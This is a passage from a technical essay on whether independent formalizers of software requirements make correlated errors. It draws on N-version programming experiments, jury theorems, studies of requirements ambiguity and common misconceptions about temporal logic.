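The first example is a requirement that formalizers never misread, though they do make slips. A formalizer gets it right with probability 0.7, and thirty different slips each have probability 0.01. Two formalizers agree with probability 0.49 + 30 × 0.0001 = 0.493, and 99% of those agreements are right. Both are wrong 9% of the time, but they make the same slip in only one in thirty of those cases.

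If a requirement has a tempting misreading, a formalizer might get it right with probability 0.3, adopt the misreading with probability 0.6, and make each of ten other slips with probability 0.01. Two independent formalizers then agree with probability 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.001 = 0.451, where 0.09 is the probability that both are right. When they agree, they are right only about 20% of the time, which is worse than the 30% for a single formalizer.

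| Formalizers | Slips: all agree | Slips: right if all agree | Misreading: all agree | Misreading: all agree and wrong | Misreading: right if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 49% | 99% | 45% | 36% | 20% |
| 3 | 34% | over 99.9% | 24% | 22% | 11% |
| 4 | 24% | over 99.9% | 14% | 13% | 6% |

Two formalizers agree about equally often in the two cases, 49% and 45% of the time. The rate of agreement alone therefore hardly distinguishes the cases, although in one, agreement is nearly conclusive evidence that the formalization is right, and in the other, the formalization they agree on is probably wrong.

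For a requirement with this misreading, a unanimous result becomes less trustworthy as the panel grows. The misreading is twice as common as the correct reading, so each additional formalizer doubles the odds that a unanimous panel has adopted it. Unanimity also becomes rarer. Three formalizers falsely agree on such a requirement 22% of the time, compared with 36% for two. A third formalizer therefore prevents some false agreements, but it prevents a larger share of the correct ones.

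Most projects will have requirements of both kinds. Suppose 95 are like the first example and 5 like the second. On average, two formalizers would agree on about 49 of the 100, and 2.1 of those agreements (4.3%) would be wrong. Three would agree on about 34, and 1.1 of those (3.2%) would be wrong. The third formalizer therefore lowers the error rate of the accepted set as a whole, even though unanimous agreement on any one of the five misread requirements is now more likely to be wrong. Nearly all the remaining false agreements are shared misreadings, because three formalizers almost never make the same slip.

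McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, proved a related result for programs. They assumed that every program has the same probability of being right and that all wrong outputs are equally likely. Under those assumptions, larger agreements become more reliable, approaching certainty, only if that probability is greater than 1 divided by the number of possible outputs. With two possible outputs, the threshold is 50%, and any two wrong programs must agree. If fifteen programs are each right 51% of the time, their unanimous answer is right 65% of the time, but if each is right 49% of the time, their unanimous answer is right only 35% of the time.

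The 1/r threshold doesn't suit the misreading example because the wrong meanings are far from equally likely. That requirement has twelve possible meanings, so the threshold is 8%. A formalizer who is right 30% of the time passes it easily, but agreement is still misleading. McAllister and colleagues recognised this problem and called equal probabilities the best case. In one of their simulations, programs had eleven possible outputs but nearly all failures produced the same wrong one, and voting was no more reliable than with two outputs. For formalizations, the safer test is whether the correct meaning is more common than each wrong one. If it isn't, unanimous panels will nearly always be wrong once they are large enough.

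The thirty formalizations that Dai and colleagues drew from one AI model fail this test, since eight shared one error and only five were correct. If the model produces that error and the correct meaning at about those rates, then when two runs agree on one or the other, the odds are 64 to 25 that they share the error. At most 28% of agreements would be correct, and fewer if runs also agree on other errors.

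The calculation assumes that both formalizers have the same probabilities. If they come from different populations, the chance that both produce meaning i is the product of two different probabilities, which is Littlewood and Miller's idea applied to meanings. Suppose the second formalizer in the misreading example belongs to a trade in which the correct meaning has probability 0.6 and the misreading 0.3. The two now agree on the correct meaning with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and on the misreading with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so an agreement is correct half the time instead of a fifth of the time.

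Experimenters should therefore also report double errors and identical errors separately. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does so, comparing how often models give the same wrong answer with how often they would by chance. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) instead focuses on programs failing on the same inputs, which matters more for voting.

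### When the text itself misleads

The errors so far have been the formalizers', but the requirement's author may have written something other than what they meant. Juries face a similar problem. Under Condorcet's classical jury theorem, if each juror is right more than half the time and their votes are independent given the truth, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors all observe the same body of evidence rather than the truth itself, so their votes can be independent only given that evidence.

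A thought experiment illustrates their argument. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors have voted "not guilty". You would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way. Under the classical theorem, the first ten votes should not change your prediction of the eleventh. Similarly, if you knew the intent of a requirement and saw ten formalizers miss it, you would suspect that the requirement's wording was misleading and that an eleventh would probably miss the intent too.

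Dietrich and List assume that each juror has a better than even chance of interpreting the evidence as an ideal observer would. They prove that as the jury grows, the majority verdict converges on the ideal observer's, and its chance of being correct converges on the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If half of all defendants are guilty, and the evidence points the wrong way in one case out of ten, then even the unanimous verdict of a jury of ten million is right only 90% of the time. Shared evidence therefore limits how accurate a jury of any size can be, whereas in earlier models where jurors follow opinion leaders, a moderate correlation between votes slowed the approach to certainty but did not prevent it.

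For formalizations, the truth is what the requirement's author intended, and the evidence is the requirement's text. If 5% of a project's requirements clearly state something their author did not mean, then any number of formalizers who read the text perfectly will agree on every requirement and be wrong on that 5%.

The misreading example fits either account. The sentence may express the intent and 60% of formalizers misunderstand it, in which case Dietrich and List's assumption fails and a bigger panel converges on the misunderstanding. Or 60% may understand the sentence correctly, but its author failed to express the intent. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the formalizations can't be used to tell them apart. The remedies differ, because better-trained formalizers would match the intent more often in the first case and less often in the second.

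A strong enough trap can make unanimous agreement weaker evidence for a whole project, even if the trap is very rare. *Too good to be true* (2016) calculates this effect for witnesses at a police line-up. If one line-up in ten thousand is biased towards the suspect, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Honest witnesses make mistakes, so ten of them would seldom all pick the same person in a fair line-up. When they do all agree, a biased line-up becomes a serious possibility.

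The same thing can happen with requirements. Suppose 99 in every hundred are like the slip example, and the wording of the other one leads 95% of formalizers to the same wrong meaning, while the remaining 5% get it right. When two formalizers agree, they are wrong 2.4% of the time. When four agree, they are wrong 3.3% of the time, and when ten agree, nearly 18%. Ten formalizers will seldom all get an ordinary requirement right, but they will quite often all misread the misleading one. The error rate rises with the number who agree only because formalizers choose the wrong meaning of the misleading requirement more often (95%) than the correct meaning of an ordinary one (70%). If they got ordinary requirements right 99% of the time, a unanimous ten would be wrong in well under 1% of cases.

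## Experiments with people who wrote the same program separately

The probability models show how separately written programs could fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first experiment designed to test whether such programs fail independently.

Engineers were already relying on separately written programs. Two of them controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. Railway signals near Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red when two programs disagreed. Researchers in two earlier experiments had counted an output as correct whenever both programs agreed on it, so they would have recorded a shared error as a success.

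### The launch-interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, the same specification for part of a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes as points in a plane and works out which of fifteen conditions they meet, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the conditions to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 240 intermediate true-or-false results and the launch decision, which is also true or false, for a total of 241.

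A research institute had run into ambiguities in an earlier specification of the same problem, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it to avoid misleading the students. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another and answered questions only by email. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to every student.

Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson generated a different set of inputs for each program because a common set would have tended to remove the same faults from all of them, and they wanted to study shared faults.

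The accepted programs ran on a million random inputs in 1984. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a 28th program, the "gold" program, which had already passed several million tests. The gold program served the same purpose as a reference reading in an experiment on formalizations.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of inputs. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million.

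The null hypothesis was that the programs failed independently. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the failure rates of the 27 programs. Under independence, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability P₁ that exactly one program fails is the sum of P₀pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over all the programs, since each term swaps one program's chance of being right for its chance of failing. What remains, P = 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the probability that at least two fail. If K is the number of inputs, out of n, on which at least two programs fail, then the statistic

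z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

should behave like a standard normal variable, which exceeds 2.33 only 1% of the time. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, and z came to 100.51. That value implies that independence would have produced about 126 coincident failures, a tenth of the number they saw.

The gap is much wider for inputs that defeated several programs at once. The expected numbers below follow from the programs' individual failure rates.

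| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 361 | less than 0.01 |

The total of 1,255 counts each input once, even an input on which eight programs failed. A project with two formalizers depends more on how often a particular pair fails together. An average pair of programs failed together on 13 inputs in a million, 36 times the rate that independence predicts. Still, a single program failed on about 700 in a million, so counting only the failures shared by both programs reduced the number by a factor of 54. This is a large benefit, but independence would have given a factor of about 1,900.

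Students at different universities wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input. In a preliminary analysis, all the faults that several programs shared appeared at both universities.

### Why the programs failed together

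Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The examples they give of unshared faults look like slips. One student wrote y[i] where y[j] belonged, which caused the program to fail 1,297 times. Several students made such slips, presumably in different places, since Knight and Leveson class them as uncorrelated.

Their examples of shared faults come from gaps in what the students knew. The specification required comparisons of angles, and four students compared the cosines instead. This works in exact arithmetic, but the students had to use a function that compared numbers to limited precision, and the cosine hardly changes for angles near zero. To three decimal places, the cosines of 0° and 1° are both 1.000. The program also had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one student checked whether the angle at one of the points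 was zero, but forgot that an angle of 180° also means a straight line.

The students who made these errors knew what the specification asked for and wrote what they meant to write, but they were wrong about arithmetic or geometry. A formalizer can go wrong in the same way by misunderstanding what a temporal operator does, and a clearer requirement will not prevent that.

Programs that shared a fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault made each of the four programs fail on at least 71 inputs, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight. The straight-line fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

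Programs could also fail together without sharing a fault. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to the code and found that both equivalent and apparently different errors had produced correlated failures. They attribute this to inputs that are special cases and cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. Three points on a line, for example, would be awkward both for a routine that measures angles and for one that draws a circle through them. If one student mishandles the case in the first routine and another in the second, both programs fail on the same input.

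Bishop suspects that the problem itself increased coincident failures, because it combines many conditions with "or", which hides errors in different programs and then reveals them on the same inputs. Bishop estimates that this masking could raise coincident failures by a factor of ten or even a hundred, and calls the launch interceptor "something of a 'worst case'". The size of the excess may therefore depend a good deal on the choice of program. The cosine and straight-line faults are harder to explain this way, because masking doesn't cause people to make the same mistake.

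### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students blamed the result on how Knight and Leveson had run the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics objected that the programs were class assignments written by students. Knight and Leveson pointed out that all the university experiments had used students, including those of their critics, who had only paid their students and employed them over a summer. They also doubted that professionals would share fewer failures, since students' mistakes might well be more random than professionals'. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience in scientific programming, yet the failures of that person's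 program correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

Avizienis also denied that this was N-version programming, because no one had imposed a rigorous development process on the students. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his own published definition, under which people write several versions independently, and had kept the students apart by the same rules as UCLA. They thought UCLA's process was more doubtful than theirs. The 64-page specification for a later UCLA experiment prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, whereas their own six-page specification stated only what the program had to do. In their view, the UCLA programs had practically identical designs, so comparing them was unlikely to reveal much. Giving formalizers a very detailed vocabulary limits their freedom in the same way.

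The argument about testing was less conclusive. The critics considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that critical software needs more. But they said that the students had already tested their programs, and that the 200 tests only checked whether a program was fit to include in the experiment. They cited Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. A plausible reason is that test designers overlook the same cases as programmers.

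The UCLA researchers based their claim to a different result on a count of faults. Testers had removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that independence is a property of failures, which the UCLA researchers had not analysed, and that different faults can cause coincident failures. They also noted that further testing after acceptance uncovered five more faults, two of which were identical. Five faults are too few to prove anything, but one would expect this pattern if shared faults are harder to find than unshared ones.

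The critics' best point, at least for formalizations, was about what counts as a joint failure. Knight and Leveson counted any input on which a majority of the programs failed. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the failing programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if its programs produce no agreed answer. This is true of a missile defence, which has to act at once. But when two formalizations are wrong in different ways, the mismatch only leads to a question for the requirement's author, so Joseph's definition suits formalizations better.

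The launch-interceptor programs seem to fail together even by that definition. Knight and Leveson repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results, and the outcome was the same. If the failing programs had been wrong about different results, separate votes would have corrected many of the errors, so the programs must mostly have been wrong about the same results. Each result is either true or false, so two programs that are wrong about the same result give the same wrong answer.

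Avizienis objected to the word "experiment" because it implies that others can repeat the procedure. Knight and Leveson had published both the procedure and the specification. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the specification to AI models in 2026.

### A second program, written twice

Knight and Leveson had warned that their result might not extend to other programs. NASA sponsored a larger test, which Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) describe in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The researchers included Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly. Sixty programmers from four universities helped develop and certify twenty versions of a program for an aircraft or spacecraft. The program estimates acceleration from eight sensors and has to keep working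 when some of them fail. Twenty teams of two each wrote a version from the same specification and together submitted over 200 questions about it, according to *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance*.

The finished programs ran on more than 900,000 inputs, and again their failures were not independent. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) used the results to compare one program with a majority vote among three. The failure rates in the table are averages over all the programs or all possible groups of three.

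| Sensors already failed | Does another sensor fail now? | Failures per million, one program | Failures per million, vote of three | Improvement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 73 | 17 | 4 |
| 0 | yes | 472 | 140 | 3 |
| 1 | no | 38 | 18 | 2 |
| 1 | yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 |
| 2 | no | 83 | 17 | 5 |
| 2 | yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 |

Three programs did better than one in every situation, but in four of the six the improvement was a factor of five or less. If the programs in the first row had failed independently, there would have been at most 0.016 failures per million, about a thousandth of the actual number. The average improvement was larger for the launch-interceptor programs, at a factor of 19, but with independent failures it would have been more than 600.

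Masking cannot explain much of this dependence, because the sensor program consists mainly of arithmetic. Bishop attributes most of it to nearly identical faults, but two dissimilar faults in the module that identifies failed sensors also caused many coincident failures. A fault in that module makes the program use too many sensors or too few. Either way, the program is likely to fail just when a sensor's status changes, so two programs with different faults fail at the same moments.

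Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), report a more favourable outcome for the same program. In 2002, 34 teams of students in Hong Kong wrote it from a corrected specification. They repeated some of the mistakes the American NASA teams had made 17 years earlier. For example, eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams failed to reduce the sensor readings to 12 bits. But after acceptance testing, only four of the 34 programs failed on any of 100,000 further inputs.

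Programs failed together on 57 of those inputs, compared with about 63 expected if the four faulty programs had failed independently, given their failure rates. Individual pairs were nevertheless far from independent. One pair failed together three times as often as expected, and another never did, although 17 joint failures were expected. With so few faulty programs, the total could easily have come out differently. All the teams also had to pass the same acceptance test of about 1,200 cases, a common filter that Knight and Leveson avoided. Such a filter makes sense for a project that wants reliable software, but it makes the result weak evidence of how often separate writers make the same mistake before testing.

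### Whether a second version is worth its cost

Even the poorer results favor several programs over one. Hatton (1997), in *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, drew on this to compare spending a project's budget on one exceptionally good program with spending it on several ordinary ones. He accepted that ordinary programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, but judged that a vote among them would still be more reliable than the best single program the money could buy. He also expected the advantage to grow as reliability improved.

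Littlewood and colleagues doubt that dependence between versions must grow as programs improve. They imitated better development by discarding the worst of the launch-interceptor programs and recalculating the improvement from voting. The improvement fell from a factor of 19 to 7 after they discarded four programs, but it was at least 25 once they had discarded nine or more, which supports Hatton. The NASA results suggest the opposite, since voting helped least in the situations where single programs were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that it is very hard to tell in advance whether dependence will rise or fall as programs improve, so we can't be sure that several versions are always better value.

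Hatton's case is stronger for comparing formalizations than for voting. Bishop calculates that if each program is fault-free with probability p, at least two out of three are fault-free with probability p²(3 − 2p). Only six of the 27 launch-interceptor programs never failed. At that rate, a voting trio has a fault-free majority 13% of the time, compared with 22% for a single program. A comparison needs only one correct version to expose a wrong one, and a pair includes at least one fault-free program about 40% of the time. However, someone has to resolve every disagreement.

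### What testing cannot establish

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, showed why no experiment could confirm that separately written programs fail independently in life-critical systems, where engineers most wanted to assume it. Aircraft systems may need a failure probability as low as one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy of such a system until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

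Independence appears to offer a way around this. Suppose three programs each run once a second and fail once in a million runs, a rate that engineers can measure. If the programs are independent, the chance that two fail together in a given hour is about one in a hundred million. If they are not, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1% with the same individual failure rates.

The probability that two programs both fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of their failures. The product is tiny, but engineers also have to show that the covariance is below the failure rate they need. Measuring a covariance that small takes about as long as testing the whole system, which they had hoped to avoid.

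A long test without coincident failures would not prove independence either. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together once in ten billion hours, but suppose the true rate is once in ten million. A century of testing would then show no joint failure about 92% of the time, and engineers who took that as proof of independence would think the pair is a thousand times safer than it is. Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can therefore refute independence for moderately reliable programs, but no feasible experiment can confirm it for extremely reliable ones.

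Formalizers are wrong far more often than flight software, so researchers can hope to count the requirements that two formalizers both get wrong. Small experiments can still miss these cases. If two formalizers are each wrong on 1% of requirements and both wrong on 0.1%, they are both wrong ten times as often as independence predicts. Yet an experiment with 200 requirements would have an 82% chance of finding no requirement that both got wrong. It would also provide little evidence about formalizers who are more accurate than the ones it tested.

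### From programs to formalizations

An equivalence check would have worked better than a vote on the launch-interceptor programs. Each of the 21 faulty programs failed a different number of times, so no two failed on exactly the same inputs. A solver comparing any two of them over all possible inputs would have found an input on which their outputs differed, so it would never have judged two faulty programs equivalent.

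A project formalizing requirements should expect somewhat worse results. A program with fifteen conditions has many places for mistakes, each of which helps distinguish it from the other versions, while a formalization of one sentence has far fewer. Repairs also make versions more alike. If two programs share one fault with identical effects and also have several faults that differ, comparing them will lead their writers to fix the differing faults, and the programs will then agree while both are still wrong.

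The number of faults found also depends on how people handle disagreements. Bishop reports that when researchers compared launch-interceptor programs and treated the majority as correct, they found 18 of 27 faults. In a test of three reactor-protection programs, researchers investigated every discrepancy and found 31 of 33. They also retested after each repair, which probably helped. But a vote always misses a fault when the outvoted program is the correct one, which is a reason to send each witness to the requirement's author.

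The idea of comparing specifications before writing any program predates these experiments. Knight and Leveson describe how Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two specifications written independently in a formal language, checked mathematically whether they were consistent, and repaired the faults this revealed. Like others at the time, Ramamoorthy's group assumed the two versions would not share errors.

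None of these experiments could measure how often separate writers misunderstand what someone wants. Knight and Leveson scored every program against the gold program, which implemented the same specification. If the specification had left out a condition that its author intended, the gold program would have left it out too, and every program that followed the text would have passed. They also tried to remove ambiguities beforehand, and believed that none of the shared faults came from the specification. Their result therefore shows that people share errors even when the text is clear, which is a concern for formalizers, who often start from less clear texts. The NASA teams also started from a less clear specification. According to *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, seven faults were similar across several of their programs. Only two of the seven were difficult, and ambiguities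 in the specification caused both.

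## How one text leads separate writers to the same misreading

Readers of an ambiguous sentence can all interpret it the same way. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, discuss a requirement much like the one for the valve. A controller must shut off the pumps if the water level in a tank "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level could mean the lowest value over those four seconds, the mean, the median or the root mean square (an average that gives extra weight to high values). The software engineers on the project never noticed the ambiguity and assumed the lowest value.

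The tank was in a vessel exposed to wind and waves. Suppose the level jumps between 95 and 115 metres every second. The mean is 105 metres, so the pumps stop under that reading. The engineers' reading uses the lowest value, 95 metres, so the pumps keep running however long this continues. The root mean square, which would be the standard interpretation in many other branches of engineering, would also stop the pumps.

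The valve sentence has the same problem. All eight readings listed earlier treat the pressure as either above the limit or not, and none averages it. Formalizers given only the yes-or-no variable p could not write an average even if they thought of one.

### Ambiguity that nobody notices

Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, use the term unconscious disambiguation for what the engineers did. A reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one, and so has no reason to ask the author what was meant.

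Formalizing an ambiguous requirement forces a choice between its meanings, but people often make that choice without noticing the other meanings. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Defect Detection Capabilities of Requirements Specification Languages*, Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues gave student teams a nine-page description of the Tamagotchi, an electronic toy pet. Each team spent at least 100 hours turning it into a model in a different specification language. The description had 57 known defects, of which 38 were ambiguities and the rest gaps or contradictions. When a team reported a problem, the description's author answered that team alone, and at the end the researchers went through the whole list of defects with every team. The teams reported ambiguities less readily than other defects, often resolved them without noticing, and misinterpreted them more often.

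In the 2001 paper by Kamsties and colleagues, people who built a model in a specification language detected 9% of the ambiguities in the document but interpreted 72% correctly, so they misread at most 28%. That is a fairly good result for guesswork, but the product was a toy, the Tamagotchi, and common sense helps a lot in guessing how a toy should work. The researchers expected unstated assumptions to be wrong more often in a more complex system.

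### Ambiguity that splits readers and ambiguity that does not

Francis Chantree, Alistair Willis and colleagues proposed judging ambiguity by its effect on a group of readers instead of by the text alone. They called an ambiguity "nocuous" if people read the text differently and "innocuous" if everyone read it the same way, and they collected human judgments of sentences containing "and" and "or". In *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011) applied the idea to pronouns such as "it" and "they".

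For a project that compares formalizations, these labels are nearly backwards. If the formalizers interpret an ambiguity differently, the disagreement leads to a question for the author, but if they all interpret it the same way, it goes unnoticed and is harmless only if the author meant the same thing.

de Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, measured how often readers agree. They drew 102 requirements from a large data-processing project that had failed. Two requirements engineers and a software engineer, none of whom knew the project, each wrote down the interpretation that seemed most fitting, and then met to compare. All three read 36 of the requirements alike. They found two meanings in 41 and three in the remaining 25. An average pair of these readers therefore agreed on about 49% of the requirements.

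Two other people checked the same 102 requirements against a list of ambiguity types. They marked 28 requirements as ambiguous that the panel had all interpreted the same way. Any of those 28 could be a case of false agreement, but probably only a few are, because the most common type of ambiguity they found was vagueness, and three people can interpret a vague phrase in the same harmless way.

De Bruijn and Dekkers also traced 40 of the serious issues that an independent test team had raised against the finished system, and found that only one came from an ambiguous requirement. The developers had known from the start that the document was unclear and had held workshops with the customer. But an issue counted as ambiguity only if the testers and the developers had read the requirement differently. If both had misread it in the same way, the testers would have raised no issue.

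### Seven sources of different readings

The formulas below use ∨ for "or", → for "if … then", ↔ for "if and only if" and G for "always". Few studies have measured how readers interpret each construction, so some of the claims below about whether readers agree or differ are inferences.

**Quantifier scope.** Kamsties and colleagues give the example "All sections have a hallway". With ∀ for "every", ∃ for "some" and H(s, h) for "section s has hallway h", it can mean ∀s ∃h H(s, h) or ∃h ∀s H(s, h). A building whose two sections have separate hallways satisfies only the first formula. Readers usually choose the same meaning here. Psycholinguistic experiments have shown that people tend to prefer one reading once they know the context, which in this case is their knowledge of buildings. If the writer had an unusual building in mind, every reader could therefore misread the sentence in the same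 way.

**"And" with "or".** Suppose an aircraft must trigger an alert if it is non-friendly and has an unknown mission or is about to enter restricted airspace. Writing n, u and r for the three conditions and a for the alert, the formula is either (n ∧ (u ∨ r)) → a or ((n ∧ u) ∨ r) → a. Only the second requires an alert for a friendly aircraft about to enter restricted airspace. Ordinary readers are likely to disagree about which is meant, because English has no rule about which word binds first. In logic, "and" takes precedence over "or", so formalizers who copy the conditions in order, without brackets, will all get the second formula without having chosen between the two.

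**Limits.** Kamsties and Paech (2000), in *Taming Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, describe a display that uses a small format "for up to 12 aircraft" and a large one otherwise. The condition for the small format can be read as n ≤ 12 or n < 12, which differ only when there are exactly twelve aircraft. Readers do disagree about limits, as the three treatments of the dialysate temperature range showed, and a solver finds the difference immediately.

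**"Until" and "unless".** Take the requirement "the alarm shall sound until the operator acknowledges it", with a for the alarm sounding and k for the acknowledgement. In temporal logic, the strong formula a U k requires the acknowledgement to come eventually and the alarm to sound up to then. The weak formula a W k, sometimes read as "a unless k", also lets the alarm sound forever if nobody acknowledges it. The two formulas differ only in that case. The weak one makes more sense here, since no alarm can guarantee a response. But logicians call the strong operator "until", so separate formalizers may well all choose it because of its name.

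A requirement with "unless" can leave unclear whose duty it describes. "The doors never open unless the lift is stationary" becomes G(o → s), with o for open doors and s for a stationary lift. A formalizer may write this as a guarantee that the software must meet, or as an assumption that a mechanical lock already enforces it. If the doors open while the lift is moving, the software violates the contract only if the formula is a guarantee. The two formalizers of Shashank's hardware queue disagreed over the same kind of question.

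**"Only if".** Nuclear power plants have a system that sends a safety injection signal when pressure falls too low, and an operator can block the signal by hand. Suppose the system permits a block (m) only if the pressure is below a threshold (l). In logic this means m → l, but in conversation people often also take it to mean that the system will permit a block whenever the pressure is below the threshold, which makes it m ↔ l. A system that refuses a block at low pressure violates only the second formula. Formalizers trained in logic will probably all choose the first, even if the requirement's author meant the second. The document that Kamsties and colleagues quote avoids the problem by using "if and only if".

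**Unstated cases.** The same document requires pressure to be low when the operator starts the block, but doesn't say whether the block may continue after the pressure recovers. If b means that a block is starting and c that one is in force, G(b → l) allows it to continue and G(c → l) does not. Under the first formula, an operator can block the signal during a shutdown, the pressure can rise to normal, and the block can still be in force when a pipe breaks a week later. Formalizers who think of this case may choose different formulas. Those who don't will write whichever formula the vocabulary suggests, and if it contains a variable for the button but none for the state of being blocked, they will all write the first.

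Requirements also often leave timing unspecified. *LTLGuard* notes that "every request is followed by a grant" may mean a grant in the same step, in the next step, or at some later step. With r for a request and g for a grant, the first two readings are G(r → g) and G(r → Xg), and a grant that comes one step after a lone request satisfies only the second. The sentence doesn't indicate which reading is meant, so readers would probably choose different ones unless their training has taught them a standard formula for it.

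A requirement may use a term of a trade, such as "minimum balance" in banking. Suppose a bank waives its monthly charge for customers who maintain a minimum balance. Let B be a customer's lowest daily balance in a month, A the average balance, M the minimum and w the waiver. The rule could be written as B ≥ M → w or as A ≥ M → w. If a customer is paid on the first and spends the money over the month, the balance may fall below M in the last week while the average stays above it. Charging this customer would violate only the second formula.

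Terms like this mean the same thing to people within a trade but different things across trades. Telephone engineers in any one country agree on what "generate a dial tone" means because their country has a standard, but the standards conflict between countries. Ambiguities that depend on such context are also the most common. Kamsties and colleagues report that reviewers of one requirements document found 54 of them and only four that came from the language alone. A project that hires two formalizers from the same trade is therefore likely to miss some of these ambiguities.

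### Errors that come from the formal language

A formalizer may understand the requirement but misunderstand the logic. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied this problem in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake while introducing temporal logic. Nobody in the audience noticed the mistake, though some of them knew the logic.

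The study distinguishes mistakes, which can have any cause, from misconceptions, which are wrong ideas about how the logic works. After a first round to develop the questions, it tested 57 students who had taken lectures on temporal logic, 29 researchers who had come across it before, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. When translating English sentences into formulas, the two groups of students got 47% of their answers wrong and the researchers 28%. The sentences were short and described things like a panel with three coloured lights.

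The most common error was to leave out "always". In the valve example, someone who wants G(p → v), an open valve whenever the pressure is high, writes p → v. That formula concerns only the first sample, so if the pressure is normal at the start, the valve can stay closed forever. About one in six student answers and one in eight researcher answers had this type of error. Two formalizations that both leave out the same "always" will pass the equivalence check. They will also pass the checks for empty formulas, because the pressure can be high at the first sample, and a closed valve at that moment would violate the formula.

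Another error recurred across the groups. For the statement that a red light is on in exactly one state, some people wrote F(red ∧ XG¬red), which requires the light to be on at some moment and stay off afterwards. A light that blinks five times before going off for good also satisfies this formula, because the fifth blink is such a moment. The writers apparently took F to pick out the first time the light comes on. Twelve students in the large group, three in the small one and two researchers in formal methods made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper, so writers who have had no contact can evidently arrive at the same wrong formula.

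Students in both groups also had wrong ideas about defaults. Some assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula mentions a change, as a variable would in most programming languages. But in temporal logic, anything the formula doesn't mention can vary freely.

Having a second person read the formula protects less than it seems to. When translating formulas into English, students were wrong in 23% and 24% of their answers and researchers in 15%. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 researchers read the strong "until" as the weak one. Suppose a formalizer with this misconception writes a U k for the alarm and means to allow for an absent operator. A reviewer with the same misconception will read the formula as the writer meant it and approve it.

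Tools can also introduce errors. The first of these two student groups wrote formulas in a language whose word for "at the next state" was "after". Some students put it between two clauses, as in ordinary English, and wrote "red after not red". The software accepted this because it inserted an "and" at any space between two terms. Anyone who used that tool and followed ordinary English could have made the same error without any warning. The researchers renamed the operator in their course, and the language's developers agreed to stop inserting "and" at spaces.

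The students' errors also fell into many categories, and two people who make different errors will fail the check. Most of the students had learned from the same instructor, which probably made their errors more alike than those of formalizers with different teachers. The researchers had no such shared background, but their most common error was still leaving out "always".

### Faults that engineers traced to the specification

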